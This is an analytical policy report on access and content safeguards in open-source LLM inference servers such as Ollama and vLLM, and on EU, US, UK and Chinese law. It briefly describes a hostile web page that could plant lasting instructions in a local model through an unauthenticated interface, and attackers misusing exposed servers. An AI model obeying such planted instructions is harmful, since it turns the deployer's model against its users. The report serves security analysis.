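Cornelißen points out that the sample nginx configuration in Ollama's own documentation only forwards requests and includes no sign-in. The examples for the tunnelling services ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel also lack sign-in. A deployer can follow the maintainers' advice to use a proxy, copy their example, and still have an open server.

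Large companies also overlook missing safeguards. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, a package for running AI agents, can use an Ollama server on the same Windows computer. According to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), this arrangement exposed Ollama's interface without authentication, and a hostile web page could have used it to plant lasting instructions in the model. A student setting up a first server, with less experience than NVIDIA's engineers, will probably overlook missing authentication too.

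A safeguard can also be lost when two programs each rely on the other to provide it. Ray Serve LLM, the part of Ray that serves language models, commonly runs them on vLLM. According to an answer in the Ray forum thread *Setup api key to call LLM via rayserve*, Ray Serve LLM ignores the environment variable that vLLM reads its key from, and developers must write their own check. If someone moves a protected vLLM server to Ray and relies on the old variable, the server no longer checks for a key.

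A proxy takes time to set up, and it can also lock out applications that can't send a key. In *AI Chat Ollama API Key*, a user's company had protected its Ollama server with a key, but the AI assistant in JetBrains' programming tools had no way to send one. The support team suggested finding another proxy to translate between the two. This problem is partly a result of Ollama's decision not to require a key on the standard server, which gives developers of other applications little reason to support one. Where applications can send a key, adding a proxy can take little work. ngrok's guide puts a token check in front of Ollama with a short configuration file, and this works on ngrok's free plan.

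The optional key that LeakIX proposes wouldn't fully solve the problem LeakIX describes. LeakIX says the key would take one environment variable and about 20 lines of code, but it also argues, convincingly, that most people follow the quick-start instructions and never configure security. Those people wouldn't set an optional key. llama.cpp has had one since December 2023, and most of the exposed llama.cpp servers that Trend Micro later counted still appeared to have no authentication. To protect people who don't think about security, Ollama would have to generate a key itself or refuse outside connections until the deployer set one, much as Redis does.

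Ollama doesn't even warn deployers when they open the server to a network, according to LeakIX. The maintainers' arguments don't explain the missing warning, because a warning would work with any sign-in system and wouldn't give anyone false confidence.

### What each party gains

Ease of use is central to how Ollama presents itself. Ollama's *All aboard open models* (2026) advertises that running a model takes "no permission, API key, or expensive server hardware". It also reports 8.9 million developers using Ollama, the kind of figure that attracts investors. Ollama therefore has a strong incentive to remove steps from the first run.

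That incentive is a weaker explanation for the missing sign-in than it seems. Someone trying Ollama on a laptop uses it only from that laptop, so they wouldn't encounter a key for outside connections until they tried to connect from a second computer. Speed doesn't explain it either, because comparing a key with a stored value takes negligible time. A guard model, by contrast, takes up memory and delays answers, so a server that ran one by default would look worse than its competitors in most speed tests.

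Maintainers may also leave safeguards off to protect their reputation, because a project can end up with a worse record for building a safeguard badly than for never building it. In June 2026, the security company Sysdig investigated an attacker who had found an open Ollama server and was using its model to run a hacking tool against other targets. Sysdig notes that no entry in the public register of software flaws covers this attack, because the attacker only used a server that its owner had left open. LiteLLM, which does have a sign-in, received an entry when that sign-in failed. Some security companies do count the missing sign-in against Ollama. *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* reports that Tenable's scanning software has rated the missing sign-in 10 out of 10 for severity since March 2026.

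#### Safeguards in paid editions

A company that gives its software away has to sell something else, and business customers are usually willing to pay for control over who can do what. LiteLLM charges for applying a check only to particular teams or keys, and in 2025 it also charged for audit logs and for single sign-on for more than a handful of users. Elastic charged for sign-in until 2019.

Open WebUI divides its features differently. In 2025, it included single sign-on and detailed permissions in its free edition and charged for custom branding and support. Paying doesn't necessarily change the default, since Red Hat's customers still have to set the key themselves on its commercial version of vLLM.

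Ollama's maintainers had been declining requests for a sign-in for well over a year before its cloud service, where teams get accounts and keys, appeared in September 2025. The dates therefore don't support the idea that they originally left it out to sell that service. The service could be a reason to leave it out today, since the volume of text it processes is more than doubling each month on average. But it could also be a reason to add one. If an owner has signed in to the cloud on an open server, strangers can use up an allowance that the owner pays for, and that customer will complain to Ollama.

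#### Deployers and platform operators

When strangers use an exposed server, its owner suffers less than the owner of a database that attackers have wiped. Sysdig describes the capacity of self-hosted models as "unmetered and unattributed". The owner isn't billed for each request, so the misuse may show up only as a slower machine or a higher electricity bill. The attacker's targets suffer more, and they had no say in how the server was set up. Access safeguards therefore resemble content safeguards in that some of the benefit goes to people other than the owner.

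Platform operators earn the same rent whether the customer or a stranger uses the machine. *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet* states that the hosting companies Hetzner, Contabo and OVH have actively marketed self-hosted AI, although the site that published it isn't a strong source. LeakIX found 12,269 open servers, 2,411 of them on those three companies' networks. Abuse complaints give operators a reason to intervene, because handling them takes staff time and a network with a bad reputation can end up on block lists. But victims can complain to the operator only if they can trace the attack to its network. When an attacker uses a server only to generate text or plan the next step, and sends the attack from elsewhere, the victim never sees the server's address.

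#### Application developers

A developer who adds a guard model to an internal tool or a small app is certain to pay for it, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. The developer also hears from users whose harmless questions the guard blocks, but nobody reports a harm that it prevented. If the application helps a user harass somebody, that person usually isn't a customer and may never learn which application was involved. Developers of public chatbots have more reason to use a guard, since a screenshot of an offensive answer can embarrass the whole company.

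### Who can approve a different default?

Many people contribute to open-source software, but far fewer can accept a change. The table shows who backed vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp in early 2026, and who made the decisions for each.

| Project | Main backers | Who can approve a changed default |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | A company of the same name, with venture capital | The company's own team |
| llama.cpp | Hugging Face, which took on its founder and his team | The founder, Georgi Gerganov, and a small group of maintainers |
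| vLLM | Inferact, a company that some of its creators founded, along with Red Hat and others | Maintainers from several organisations |
| SGLang | RadixArk, a company that some of its developers founded, and the non-profit LMSYS | A core group of developers |

Control is more concentrated at Ollama than at the other three. Morgan and his co-founder, Michael Chiang, previously built Kitematic, a program that made Docker easier to use, and sold it to Docker in 2015. *Kitematic founders nab $65 million USD to help devs run open-source AI* (Rieger, 2026) describes Ollama as Canadian-founded and based in Palo Alto. *Ollama raises $65M for its open-model AI platform* (Dina, 2026) reports that the venture capital firm Theory Ventures led the latest funding round, which brought the total to $88 million. The founders could add a sign-in in the next release. Their investors could presumably press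 them to, but there is no public sign that any has.

llama.cpp shows how much can depend on one maintainer's view. ShadovvBeast (2023), in *Implement optional API Key Authentication for Secure Server-Client Communication*, offered that project much the same thing that contributors later offered Ollama. Gerganov adjusted the naming style in the code, approved it on 15 December 2023 and merged it. This was about two months after the first request to Ollama. Both projects run models on ordinary computers, and Ollama was built on llama.cpp's engine, so the technical circumstances can't account for much of the difference.

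Changing a default in vLLM requires wider agreement. The PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts the project, and maintainers discuss large changes in public proposals before accepting them. This makes it harder for one company to block a safeguard for commercial reasons. It also slows disruptive changes such as a stricter network default, which would break start-up scripts at many of the companies whose engineers maintain the project.

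The licences allow people who disagree with the maintainers to publish their own version. The contributors whose code Ollama declined could have done this, but they would have had to merge every new release into their version and persuade people to switch. Packagers are in a better position because deployers already get the software from them. Red Hat, or whoever publishes a popular container image, could require a key without the maintainers' approval.

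### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The idea is useful here even apart from legal liability, because it separates who caused a problem from who could fix it with the least effort. Who could fix it most easily differs between access safeguards and content safeguards.

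#### Access

By a rough calculation, Ollama's maintainers could prevent unwanted access with less total work than its deployers could. Suppose a deployer needs one hour to set up a proxy with a sign-in but only five minutes to copy a key that the server has generated, and the maintainers need 500 hours to build and look after the key feature. About ten thousand Ollama servers are open on a given day. Protecting them with proxies would take 10,000 hours, while protecting them with generated keys would take about 1,330, of which 830 would be deployers' time and 500 the maintainers'.

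The new key would also inconvenience people who already have a proxy or a private network. If each of them lost five minutes, the saving of about 8,670 hours would disappear if there were more than 104,000 such people. Nobody knows how many there are, but a program with millions of users could well have more than that. The maintainers could reduce the burden by adding a setting that tells the server a proxy handles sign-in. If using it took each person one minute, the break-even point would rise to about 520,000 people. The calculation leaves out applications that can't send a key, which would stop working until their developers updated them. It also leaves out the attacks that the key would prevent, though preventing them is the main reason to have one.

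Platform operators can help too, because a firewall that blocks incoming connections by default protects every program on the machine. Amazon's cloud blocks them on a new machine until the customer allows them, while Hetzner leaves customers to add a firewall themselves. Amazon's cloud business is many times larger than Hetzner's, but LeakIX found only 1,686 open Ollama servers at Amazon and 1,004 at Hetzner. Some of the Amazon servers may be decoys, given what Censys found there. Hetzner's higher number relative to its size is what one would expect if default firewalls work, but its low prices probably contribute by attracting more hobbyists. An operator's firewall can't help once the customer opens the port, and it doesn't cover computers at home.

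#### Content

The maintainers of an inference server are badly placed to choose a default content filter. Each machine would need room for a second model to do the filtering, including the many machines used only by their owners, and no single policy would suit everyone. An application's developer knows whether it serves children or chemists, can test a filter on real requests, and can remove it if it blocks too much. When the risk comes from carelessness, such as a public chatbot that nobody thought to screen, the developer can prevent harm with the least effort.

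Maintainers could still make it easier to add a guard model. Gateways such as LiteLLM can already call one, but the deployer has to install and configure the gateway. A developer who connects an application directly to the inference server has to write the code that calls the guard. If vLLM or Ollama let deployers name a guard model in a setting and then called it automatically, neither step would be necessary. The setting could stay off by default, so it would add no overhead for people who didn't want a guard. It would also let the server screen requests that bypass the application and any gateway, which a separate guard can't do.

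A company that hosts models for many customers has an advantage over individual developers because it can run one guard for all of those customers, so the hardware is rarely idle, and can notice an account that repeatedly rewords the same forbidden request. SentinelLABS points out that self-hosted servers lack this kind of central monitoring and abuse prevention.

None of this helps much when the deployer intends harm. They won't install a guard, and they can remove one that comes with the software. On their own hardware, the only content safeguard they haven't chosen themselves is the model's training. The publisher pays for that training once and it covers every copy, so the cost per user is low. But someone with enough skill can undo the training, and other people can then download the altered model.

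## What does the law now require of serving software?

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom or China clearly requires the maintainers of a free inference server to ship it with an access key, a local-only address or a content check. Most duties fall on whoever turns the software into a working service. The EU has gone furthest. From December 2027, one of its laws will require companies that sell software to ship it with secure defaults.

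| EU rule | Applies from | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of exploited flaws (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers |
| Marking of AI output (AI Act) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Providers of AI systems |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images without consent or of children (AI Act) | 2 December 2026 | Providers and deployers |
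| Liability for defective software (Product Liability Directive) | 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers |
| Secure default configuration (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers |
| High-risk AI systems (AI Act) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Mainly providers |

Three of these dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules, gave existing systems four more months to start marking their output, and added the ban on sexual images.

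### Provider, deployer or supplier?

The AI Act places most duties on the provider of an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider is someone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system under their own authority, other than for personal activities. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a deployer is someone who takes responsibility both for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is actually used, including its outputs, even if they have no technical control of it.

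These legal roles don't match the roles in a serving stack. An inference server comes without a model, and under the Act's recitals (the explanations before its articles), a model becomes an AI system only when other components, such as a user interface, are added. A company that combines vLLM, an open-weight model and a chat window for its staff has therefore probably developed an AI system and put it into service. That would make the company both the provider and the deployer, while vLLM's maintainers have only supplied a component.

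Ollama is harder to classify. Its desktop application has a chat window and downloads whichever model the user picks, so it is close to a complete AI system. If a regulator treated it as one, its open-source licence wouldn't remove every duty. As Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) points out, the Act exempts open-source AI systems only if they are not high-risk and do not fall under the articles on banned practices or transparency.

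Component suppliers have their own duty under Article 25(4), which concerns high-risk systems such as those that sort job applications or prioritise emergency patients. The provider of such a system and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the rule exists because a provider that depends on other companies' parts can't otherwise meet its own obligations.

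The current text of the European Commission's *Article 25* exempts anyone who releases tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. *Recital 89* only encourages these developers to document their work. Under Recital 103, the Act's open-source exceptions don't cover components that are monetised, for example through paid technical support. The community release of vLLM should therefore be exempt, but Red Hat's paid version probably isn't.

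But losing the exemption would not force Red Hat to change a default. Article 25(4) covers information and assistance, so a supplier could comply and still ship a server that requires no key. The Digital Omnibus introduced fines for breaching the article, but the article applies only when the high-risk rules do.

The exemption also doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, which include most of the well-known open-weight ones. Read literally, the article requires a publisher such as Meta or Mistral to have a written agreement with every provider that builds a high-risk system on one of its models, even if the provider only downloaded the model. A detailed licence might be enough, but the article doesn't say so.

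### Marking generated text

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The duty applies to systems, not to models or inference servers. A developer who builds a public chatbot on vLLM must therefore find a way to mark the chatbot's answers, even though vLLM has no watermark option and its maintainers have no duty to add one.

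Many private deployments don't have to mark their output. The Commission's guidelines exclude source code, very short outputs and text that passes only between machines. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, notes that they also exclude output from closed environments, provided it stays within the organisation and is protected by safeguards such as access controls. A company might therefore struggle to show that its internal assistant qualified if the server were open to the internet and didn't require a key.

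For systems that do have to mark their output, a voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) summarises the final version, published on 10 June 2026:

- Free-form text of more than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, needs a watermark.
- Shorter text needs no mark.
- Other content generally needs at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark.
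- Providers must make their watermark detectors work with one another's by 2 February 2027.

According to Orrick, text inside a PDF or Word file counts as other content because the file can carry metadata. The code also lets providers restrict text detectors to experts such as researchers and fact-checkers, because text watermarks are less reliable than image watermarks.

The first draft of the code would have given model publishers a larger role in marking. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that it suggested building a mark into the parameters of open-weight models during training. Such a mark could have survived a move from one inference server to another, unlike the watermarks in Transformers. Freshfields notes that the final code softened the requirements for model-level marking. A system's provider can still rely on the model publisher's built-in mark, but Stephenson Harwood warns that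 the provider must show that the mark works.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Those that don't sign can use another method if they can show that it is effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems. In principle, a gateway could keep fingerprints of every answer and let people check a text against them, without any change to the inference server. But a small edit can stop a text from matching a simple fingerprint, and the code treats logs and fingerprints only as a supplement to a watermark. Providers may take cost and the state of the art into account, so it is uncertain how much a regulator will expect from a small company that runs an open-weight model.

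### The image ban

The new ban is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring a content filter in widely available software. It covers realistic sexual images, video and audio of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system that is meant to produce such material, or one that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards when such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result.

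The European Union's Digital Omnibus gives examples of suitable safeguards, including training the model to refuse, checking prompts at runtime and filtering outputs. These safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them that don't involve significant technical changes. A filter that a user can turn off with a single setting may not meet that requirement. The regulation's provisions on how a provider should respond to reported misuse take open-source releases into account, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

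A text-only model on vLLM falls outside the ban, but an image generator could fall within it. The maintainers of Diffusers and ComfyUI could argue that their programs are only components, because they need a separate model to produce anything. That defence would be much weaker for someone who packages ComfyUI with a model and publishes them as a ready-made image generator. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices.

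A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making this material. Running an unfiltered image generator for lawful work is still legal.

### Secure defaults under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers products with digital elements, including software sold on its own. Its first annex requires manufacturers to supply products with a secure default configuration, protect them against unauthorised access by suitable means such as authentication, and limit the interfaces open to attack. Manufacturers apply these requirements according to their own assessment of the risks. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration, but only for a tailor-made product.

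The Act requires a secure default separately from the absence of known exploitable vulnerabilities, so a regulator could object to an open default, such as Ray's missing sign-in, without first proving that it is a vulnerability. Whether a missing sign-in counts as a vulnerability still matters for the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, which has applied since September. If it doesn't count, a manufacturer may not have to report that attackers are using it.

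According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), most of the Act's obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then must meet the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The European Commission published guidance on the meaning of "substantial modification" in July 2026, but Thomas Murray (2026), a risk consultancy, points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the term definitively.

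#### Which open-source projects fall outside it?

The Act applies to software supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission explains that publishing open-source software without monetising it isn't a commercial activity, and that people who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Obligations* (2026) adds that a project can accept donations and remain exempt if it makes no profit.

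The Act's recitals also recognise ways of making money other than charging for the software, such as paid support that brings in more than it costs and platforms through which a company sells other services. The table applies these tests to the main projects. Its classifications are inferences from the Act and what is known about each project's funding, not official decisions.

| Software | Likely status | Must it have a secure default from December 2027? |
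|---|---|---|
| vLLM, community release | Not monetised by the foundation that hosts it | No |
| vLLM, Red Hat's paid version | Commercial product | Yes |
| llama.cpp | Free, though Hugging Face employs its main developers | Probably not |
| Ollama | Free, but connected to the company's paid cloud service | Probably |
| LiteLLM, paid edition | Commercial product | Yes |
| LiteLLM, free edition | Free, from a company that sells an extended version | Unclear |

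Ollama's maintainers could argue that the local-only address already makes an ordinary installation secure by default, but that argument is harder to make for the container image. A regulator could also ask whether Ollama protects users adequately against unauthorised access, given how often they open it to a network. The company is based in California, but the Act covers any product that a manufacturer makes available in the EU.

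The Act defines open-source software stewards as legal persons that provide sustained support for the development of open-source software used in business. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts vLLM, probably qualifies. Stewards must have a documented policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of flaws, and they must cooperate with regulators. They also have some duties to report exploited flaws and serious incidents. They do not have to provide a secure default, and regulators can't fine them for breaking the Act. A foundation could therefore meet its obligations while vLLM continued to start without a key.

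The rules may still affect community releases indirectly. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has developed. If Red Hat changed a default in its own version, it would also have a practical reason to propose the change to the main project, because maintaining the difference takes ongoing work, but the other maintainers would not have to accept it.

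### Liability for defective software

The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Software now counts as a product, whether the user installs it or reaches it through a cloud service.

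Open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The exemption protects the maintainers, but an injured person may still have a claim. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, it is liable for defects in that software too.

Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective considers its instructions, its foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements that apply to it. If the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question, the court presumes a defect unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. An insecure default could trigger that presumption once the Cyber Resilience Act's main rules apply. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability to the victim by contract, or reduce it by blaming a third party, such as an attacker who got in through the defect.

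The range of harm the directive covers is much narrower. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't purely professional, or the loss or corruption of private data. A company whose exposed server ran up a large electricity bill cannot claim. Someone whose confidential chats leaked can claim only if the leak caused one of the listed kinds of damage.

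### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

US federal guidance recommends much the same thing as the Cyber Resilience Act requires, but it has no legal force of its own. In *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners urge manufacturers to ship products that are secure without extra configuration. They suggest replacing "hardening guides", which tell customers how to make a product safe, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of relaxing a safe default. Most of vLLM's security guide is a hardening guide in this sense.

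The government has also given up some of its influence as a customer. Federal agencies used to need a signed statement from each software supplier that the supplier followed secure development practices, although free open-source software that an agency obtained directly was exempt. The White House budget office withdrew the general requirement in January 2026 and let each agency decide whether to ask for the statement.

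A company that sells insecure software in the US can still face action under general consumer law. In 2016 the router maker ASUS settled a Federal Trade Commission case brought partly over a default that let anyone on the internet read files on customers' storage devices. ASUS sold a consumer product and had advertised its security, so the case would be difficult to apply to volunteers who publish a server with a frank warning.

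State AI laws mostly regulate the people who offer a service. The following were on the books at the start of 2026:

- California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which in practice means some kind of content safeguard.
- Another California law requires health facilities to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their care, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it.
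- Texas bans deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, so a deployer who merely forgot a filter wouldn't break that rule.

Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI but postponed it before it took effect. From January 2027, California will prohibit websites from knowingly offering downloads of generative AI systems that don't put the state's required hidden disclosures in their output. The rule covers images, video and audio, so it doesn't affect text models, but it is unusual in placing a duty on the distributor.

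Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers and operators should control access to their models and protect the interfaces through which other programs use them. An operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured component should be able to justify the choice in writing. A British company that followed the code would therefore have to record why it was using a server with no authentication, but the code doesn't require anyone to supply a more secure one. British law bans shared default passwords on consumer devices such as cameras and routers, but the ban doesn't cover programs that people install on their own computers.

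Chinese authorities have been more willing to name particular programs. In March 2025 China's cybersecurity notification centre warned that Ollama's default configuration opened its port without authentication. This is true of the container image but not of an ordinary installation. The centre advised users to restrict the port to local access and add authentication. China's national vulnerability database also lists the missing authentication as a flaw. In February 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned, through a database it runs, that OpenClaw could be highly insecure if left on its default settings or configured badly, and told organisations to check whether their gateways were open to the internet.

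These warnings are advice to deployers and don't require the maintainers to change anything. They can still affect what software government bodies use. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had told state-run companies and government agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers.

China's rules on content are stricter, and they also apply to the service. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to prevent illegal content, and since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated material. The 2023 rules don't cover companies that use a model only internally. A deployer who offers an unfiltered model to the public in China could therefore break the law even if the software is legal to publish.

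### One hospital, two versions of vLLM

Suppose a private hospital in the EU uses an open-weight model to summarise patients' records and draft discharge letters. The hospital runs vLLM on its own machine with the default settings, so the server accepts connections from anyone on the hospital network without a key. Someone on that network tampers with the model. A letter then gives the wrong dose, the doctor misses the mistake, and a patient is injured.

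#### The community release

If the hospital installed the free version, nobody upstream had a legal duty to provide a safe default. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to vLLM's maintainers, and the foundation's duties as a steward don't cover particular settings. The open-source licence provides the software as is, without a warranty.

EU data protection law requires the hospital to secure patients' records, even if someone else chose the software's default settings. The hospital is also probably the assistant's manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, whose definition includes those who develop a product for their own use. If so, the patient could claim from the hospital even though the defect came from free software. A public hospital might have a defence, because the directive covers a product put into service only if this is done in the course of a commercial activity.

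#### The paid distribution

If the hospital bought Red Hat's version, no statute in December 2026 yet requires Red Hat to give it a secure default, so the hospital has only what its contract and general law provide. From 11 December 2027, Red Hat will have to provide a secure default in versions that fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, and regulators will be able to enforce this. It is less certain that the default must include a compulsory key. Red Hat could argue that customers run the server inside a platform that already controls access, and a regulator would have to judge whether Red Hat's risk assessment supports that.

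The patient's position improves sooner, because if Red Hat released the version after 8 December 2026, the patient could claim from Red Hat as well as from the hospital, provided the default made the assistant defective. Red Hat would probably reply that its manual explains how to set a key and that the hospital designed the system badly. The patient's lawyers could answer that a hospital network is a foreseeable place to run the program, and that Red Hat's table of unprotected paths leaves out several that vLLM's own guide lists. A court could hold each company liable for the full amount and leave them to divide it between themselves.

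The table shows the position for each version, assuming the hospital installs a new release after the relevant rule takes effect.

| What the hospital might expect from its supplier | Community release | Paid distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A secure default, December 2026 | No | Only if the contract promises one |
| A secure default, from 11 December 2027 | No | Yes, in line with the risk assessment |
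| Compensation for an injured patient | No | Possibly, for releases after 8 December 2026 |
| Written terms on information and help | No | Only if the system is high-risk |
| A guard model that is on by default | No | No |
| A watermark | No | No |

A tool that drafts letters is probably not high-risk. If the hospital used the same model to decide which emergency patients to see first, that system would be high-risk, and Red Hat would have to agree terms with the hospital once the rules for high-risk systems apply. The hospital would also need a system that records events automatically, but vLLM's request log is off by default.

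The hospital has to deal with marking whichever version it uses. Its letters go outside the organisation, to patients and family doctors, and a summary goes beyond the standard editing that the rules exempt. If the assistant only translated existing letters, the answer would be less clear, because Stephenson Harwood lists translations as exempt while Orrick lists them as not exempt.

Because the letters leave the hospital as PDFs, the application that creates them could add signed metadata without any change to vLLM. A hospital that had signed the code would also need to watermark the text, and someone would have to write an add-on for the inference server to do that. A hospital that hadn't signed could argue that metadata alone is enough. But the Commission's guidelines accept weakly protected metadata only in narrow cases, such as a closed and controlled environment, and it would be hard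 to argue that a letter stays in such an environment when a patient can copy it into an email.

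## Should policy target serving software?

Maintainers choose most of the defaults in free serving software. A government could change those defaults directly, by regulating or funding the software, or it could place duties on the deployers, platform operators and model publishers around it. The evidence for acting on access defaults is much stronger than the evidence for acting on content defaults.

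### What a government could do

| Option | What it would require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mandated secure defaults | A law that states what a newly installed server must refuse and which maintainers it binds | Deployers who turn the setting off or run an old release |
| Purchasing rules | Public bodies that accept only software that passes a set test | Other customers, unless the supplier sells everyone the same version |
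| Funding for maintainers | Grants for work on safeguards, and someone to judge the results | Projects whose maintainers don't want the feature |
| Duties on platform operators | Firewalls that are closed by default, and warnings to customers with open servers | Computers in homes and offices |
| Duties on deployers | Checks on access and content before a service goes live | People who never learn of the duty |
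| Duties on model publishers | Risk tests before release, or limits on who may download a model | Models already released, and any server left open |

A law on defaults has to define which projects it covers, and that definition can determine whether open-source software is included. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to sort users into age brackets, and it originally covered free systems such as Linux. After protests, lawmakers drafted an exemption for anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact* reports that the state Senate passed the amended bill by 40 votes to 0 in August 2026, and the Assembly by 69 to 0.

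If a rule on serving software had the same exemption, it would cover almost nothing, because vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama all have licences of this kind. EFF, a digital rights group, also says the wording leaves unclear what happens when a company builds an exempt system into a commercial product. Under EU law, the exemption depends instead on whether the supplier makes money from the software, so a free licence alone isn't enough to qualify.

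Lee, Li and Widder (2026) argue for public funding in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*. They examined 7,681 changes that llama.cpp's maintainers merged between March 2023 and March 2026. Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes in the earliest quarters but about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. The founder's company had early investors but no clear way to pay for long-term maintenance, and its team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Lee and colleagues propose grants modelled on a US National Science Foundation programme for the organisations behind open-source projects.

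Private money is available too. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others for open-source security in general.

Money would help most where a safeguard takes a lot of work, such as distributing Ray's tokens across a cluster or checking every path in vLLM's web interface. It would probably have done little about Ollama's missing sign-in, because contributors had already written the code for free and the maintainers declined it.

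Platform operators can act on every rented machine in their networks, whatever software the customer has chosen. A law could require them to block incoming connections by default, look for open inference servers and warn the owners. SentinelLABS considers such controls workable in the cloud, where an operator can disable a server, but often not on home connections. It also calls nearly a fifth of the exposed hosts anonymous because its classification returned no network type for them. That label probably overstates the difficulty of tracing them, since a network of unknown type still has an operator who may know the customer.

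Most existing duties fall on deployers. New duties on them would reach companies with lawyers, but someone who hasn't looked at their own server's list of models for five months is unlikely to read a new regulation.

Proposals for model publishers mostly concern the release itself. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests several tiers of openness, with a risk assessment to decide each model's tier. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, a US government page from 2024, lists bans on wide distribution, export controls and licences for firms that want a model's parameters. These measures apply before anyone downloads the model, which matters because nobody can recall the copies. However, a publisher doesn't choose a server's address or key, so none of the measures would close an open server. The US government also puts little pressure on publishers at present. The White House's voluntary testing framework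 of August 2026 leaves out open-weight models, according to Park, in *White House AI Framework Excludes Open-Weight Models From Federal Security Review*.

Lee and colleagues suggest a different duty for publishers of large models, who would have to supply a tested way to run them on at least one system that doesn't depend on NVIDIA's software. They found that the typical model publisher had contributed nothing to the llama.cpp code that runs its own models, and left the work to the core team and outsiders. The proposal is meant to improve compatibility rather than safety, but a government could ask for a tested guard model and safety prompt in the same package, though deployers could still leave these out.

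### Few projects, many deployers

SentinelLABS describes the exposed Ollama servers as a "governance inversion". Responsibility is spread across thousands of home networks and server closets, while the servers depend on a few model families from a small number of laboratories. Traditional rules assume the reverse, with a central operator and many suppliers. One compressed file format also appeared on 48% of the hosts, so a flaw in how models in that format handle certain inputs could affect a large share of them at once. SentinelLABS calls for monitoring models after release, procedures for disclosing flaws, and coordinated responses to misuse.

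This account leaves out the software between the publishers and the deployers. The researchers searched only for Ollama, so their scan can't show how concentrated serving software is in general. But it does show that one team's decision can affect many machines, because a new Ollama default could have applied on any of the 175,108 hosts they found, provided its owner installed the new release. A deployer can close ports only on their own machines, and a publisher can't do it for them.

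A default protects people who never choose a setting, as Redis's protected mode did. Requiring an API key by default would protect them with few drawbacks, whereas a default guard model would slow the server and block some harmless requests.

Despite the concentration, a regulator would have to deal with each server project separately. Lee and colleagues point out that Ollama and LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, both depend on llama.cpp's code. But Ollama has its own web interface, so its users never got llama.cpp's optional key.

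### What if the deployer changes the code?

Deployers can turn off or remove default safety settings on their own machines, so the case for targeting those defaults with policy depends on how many deployers would want to do this and whether any other control would stop them.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. Six monitor what happens, for example by counting each customer's tokens. Seven verify it, for example with cryptographic evidence of which model is running. The other seven enforce limits; they include output filters, rate limits and sandboxes. Fifteen of the 20 have commercial building blocks in use today.

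Ansari then asks how well each mechanism would work against people with different roles and resources. The table gives the number rated adequate out of 20.

| Resources of the adversary | Adequate against a deployer | Adequate against a user |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 13 |
| Medium | 2 | 6 |
| High, such as a state | 0 | 3 |

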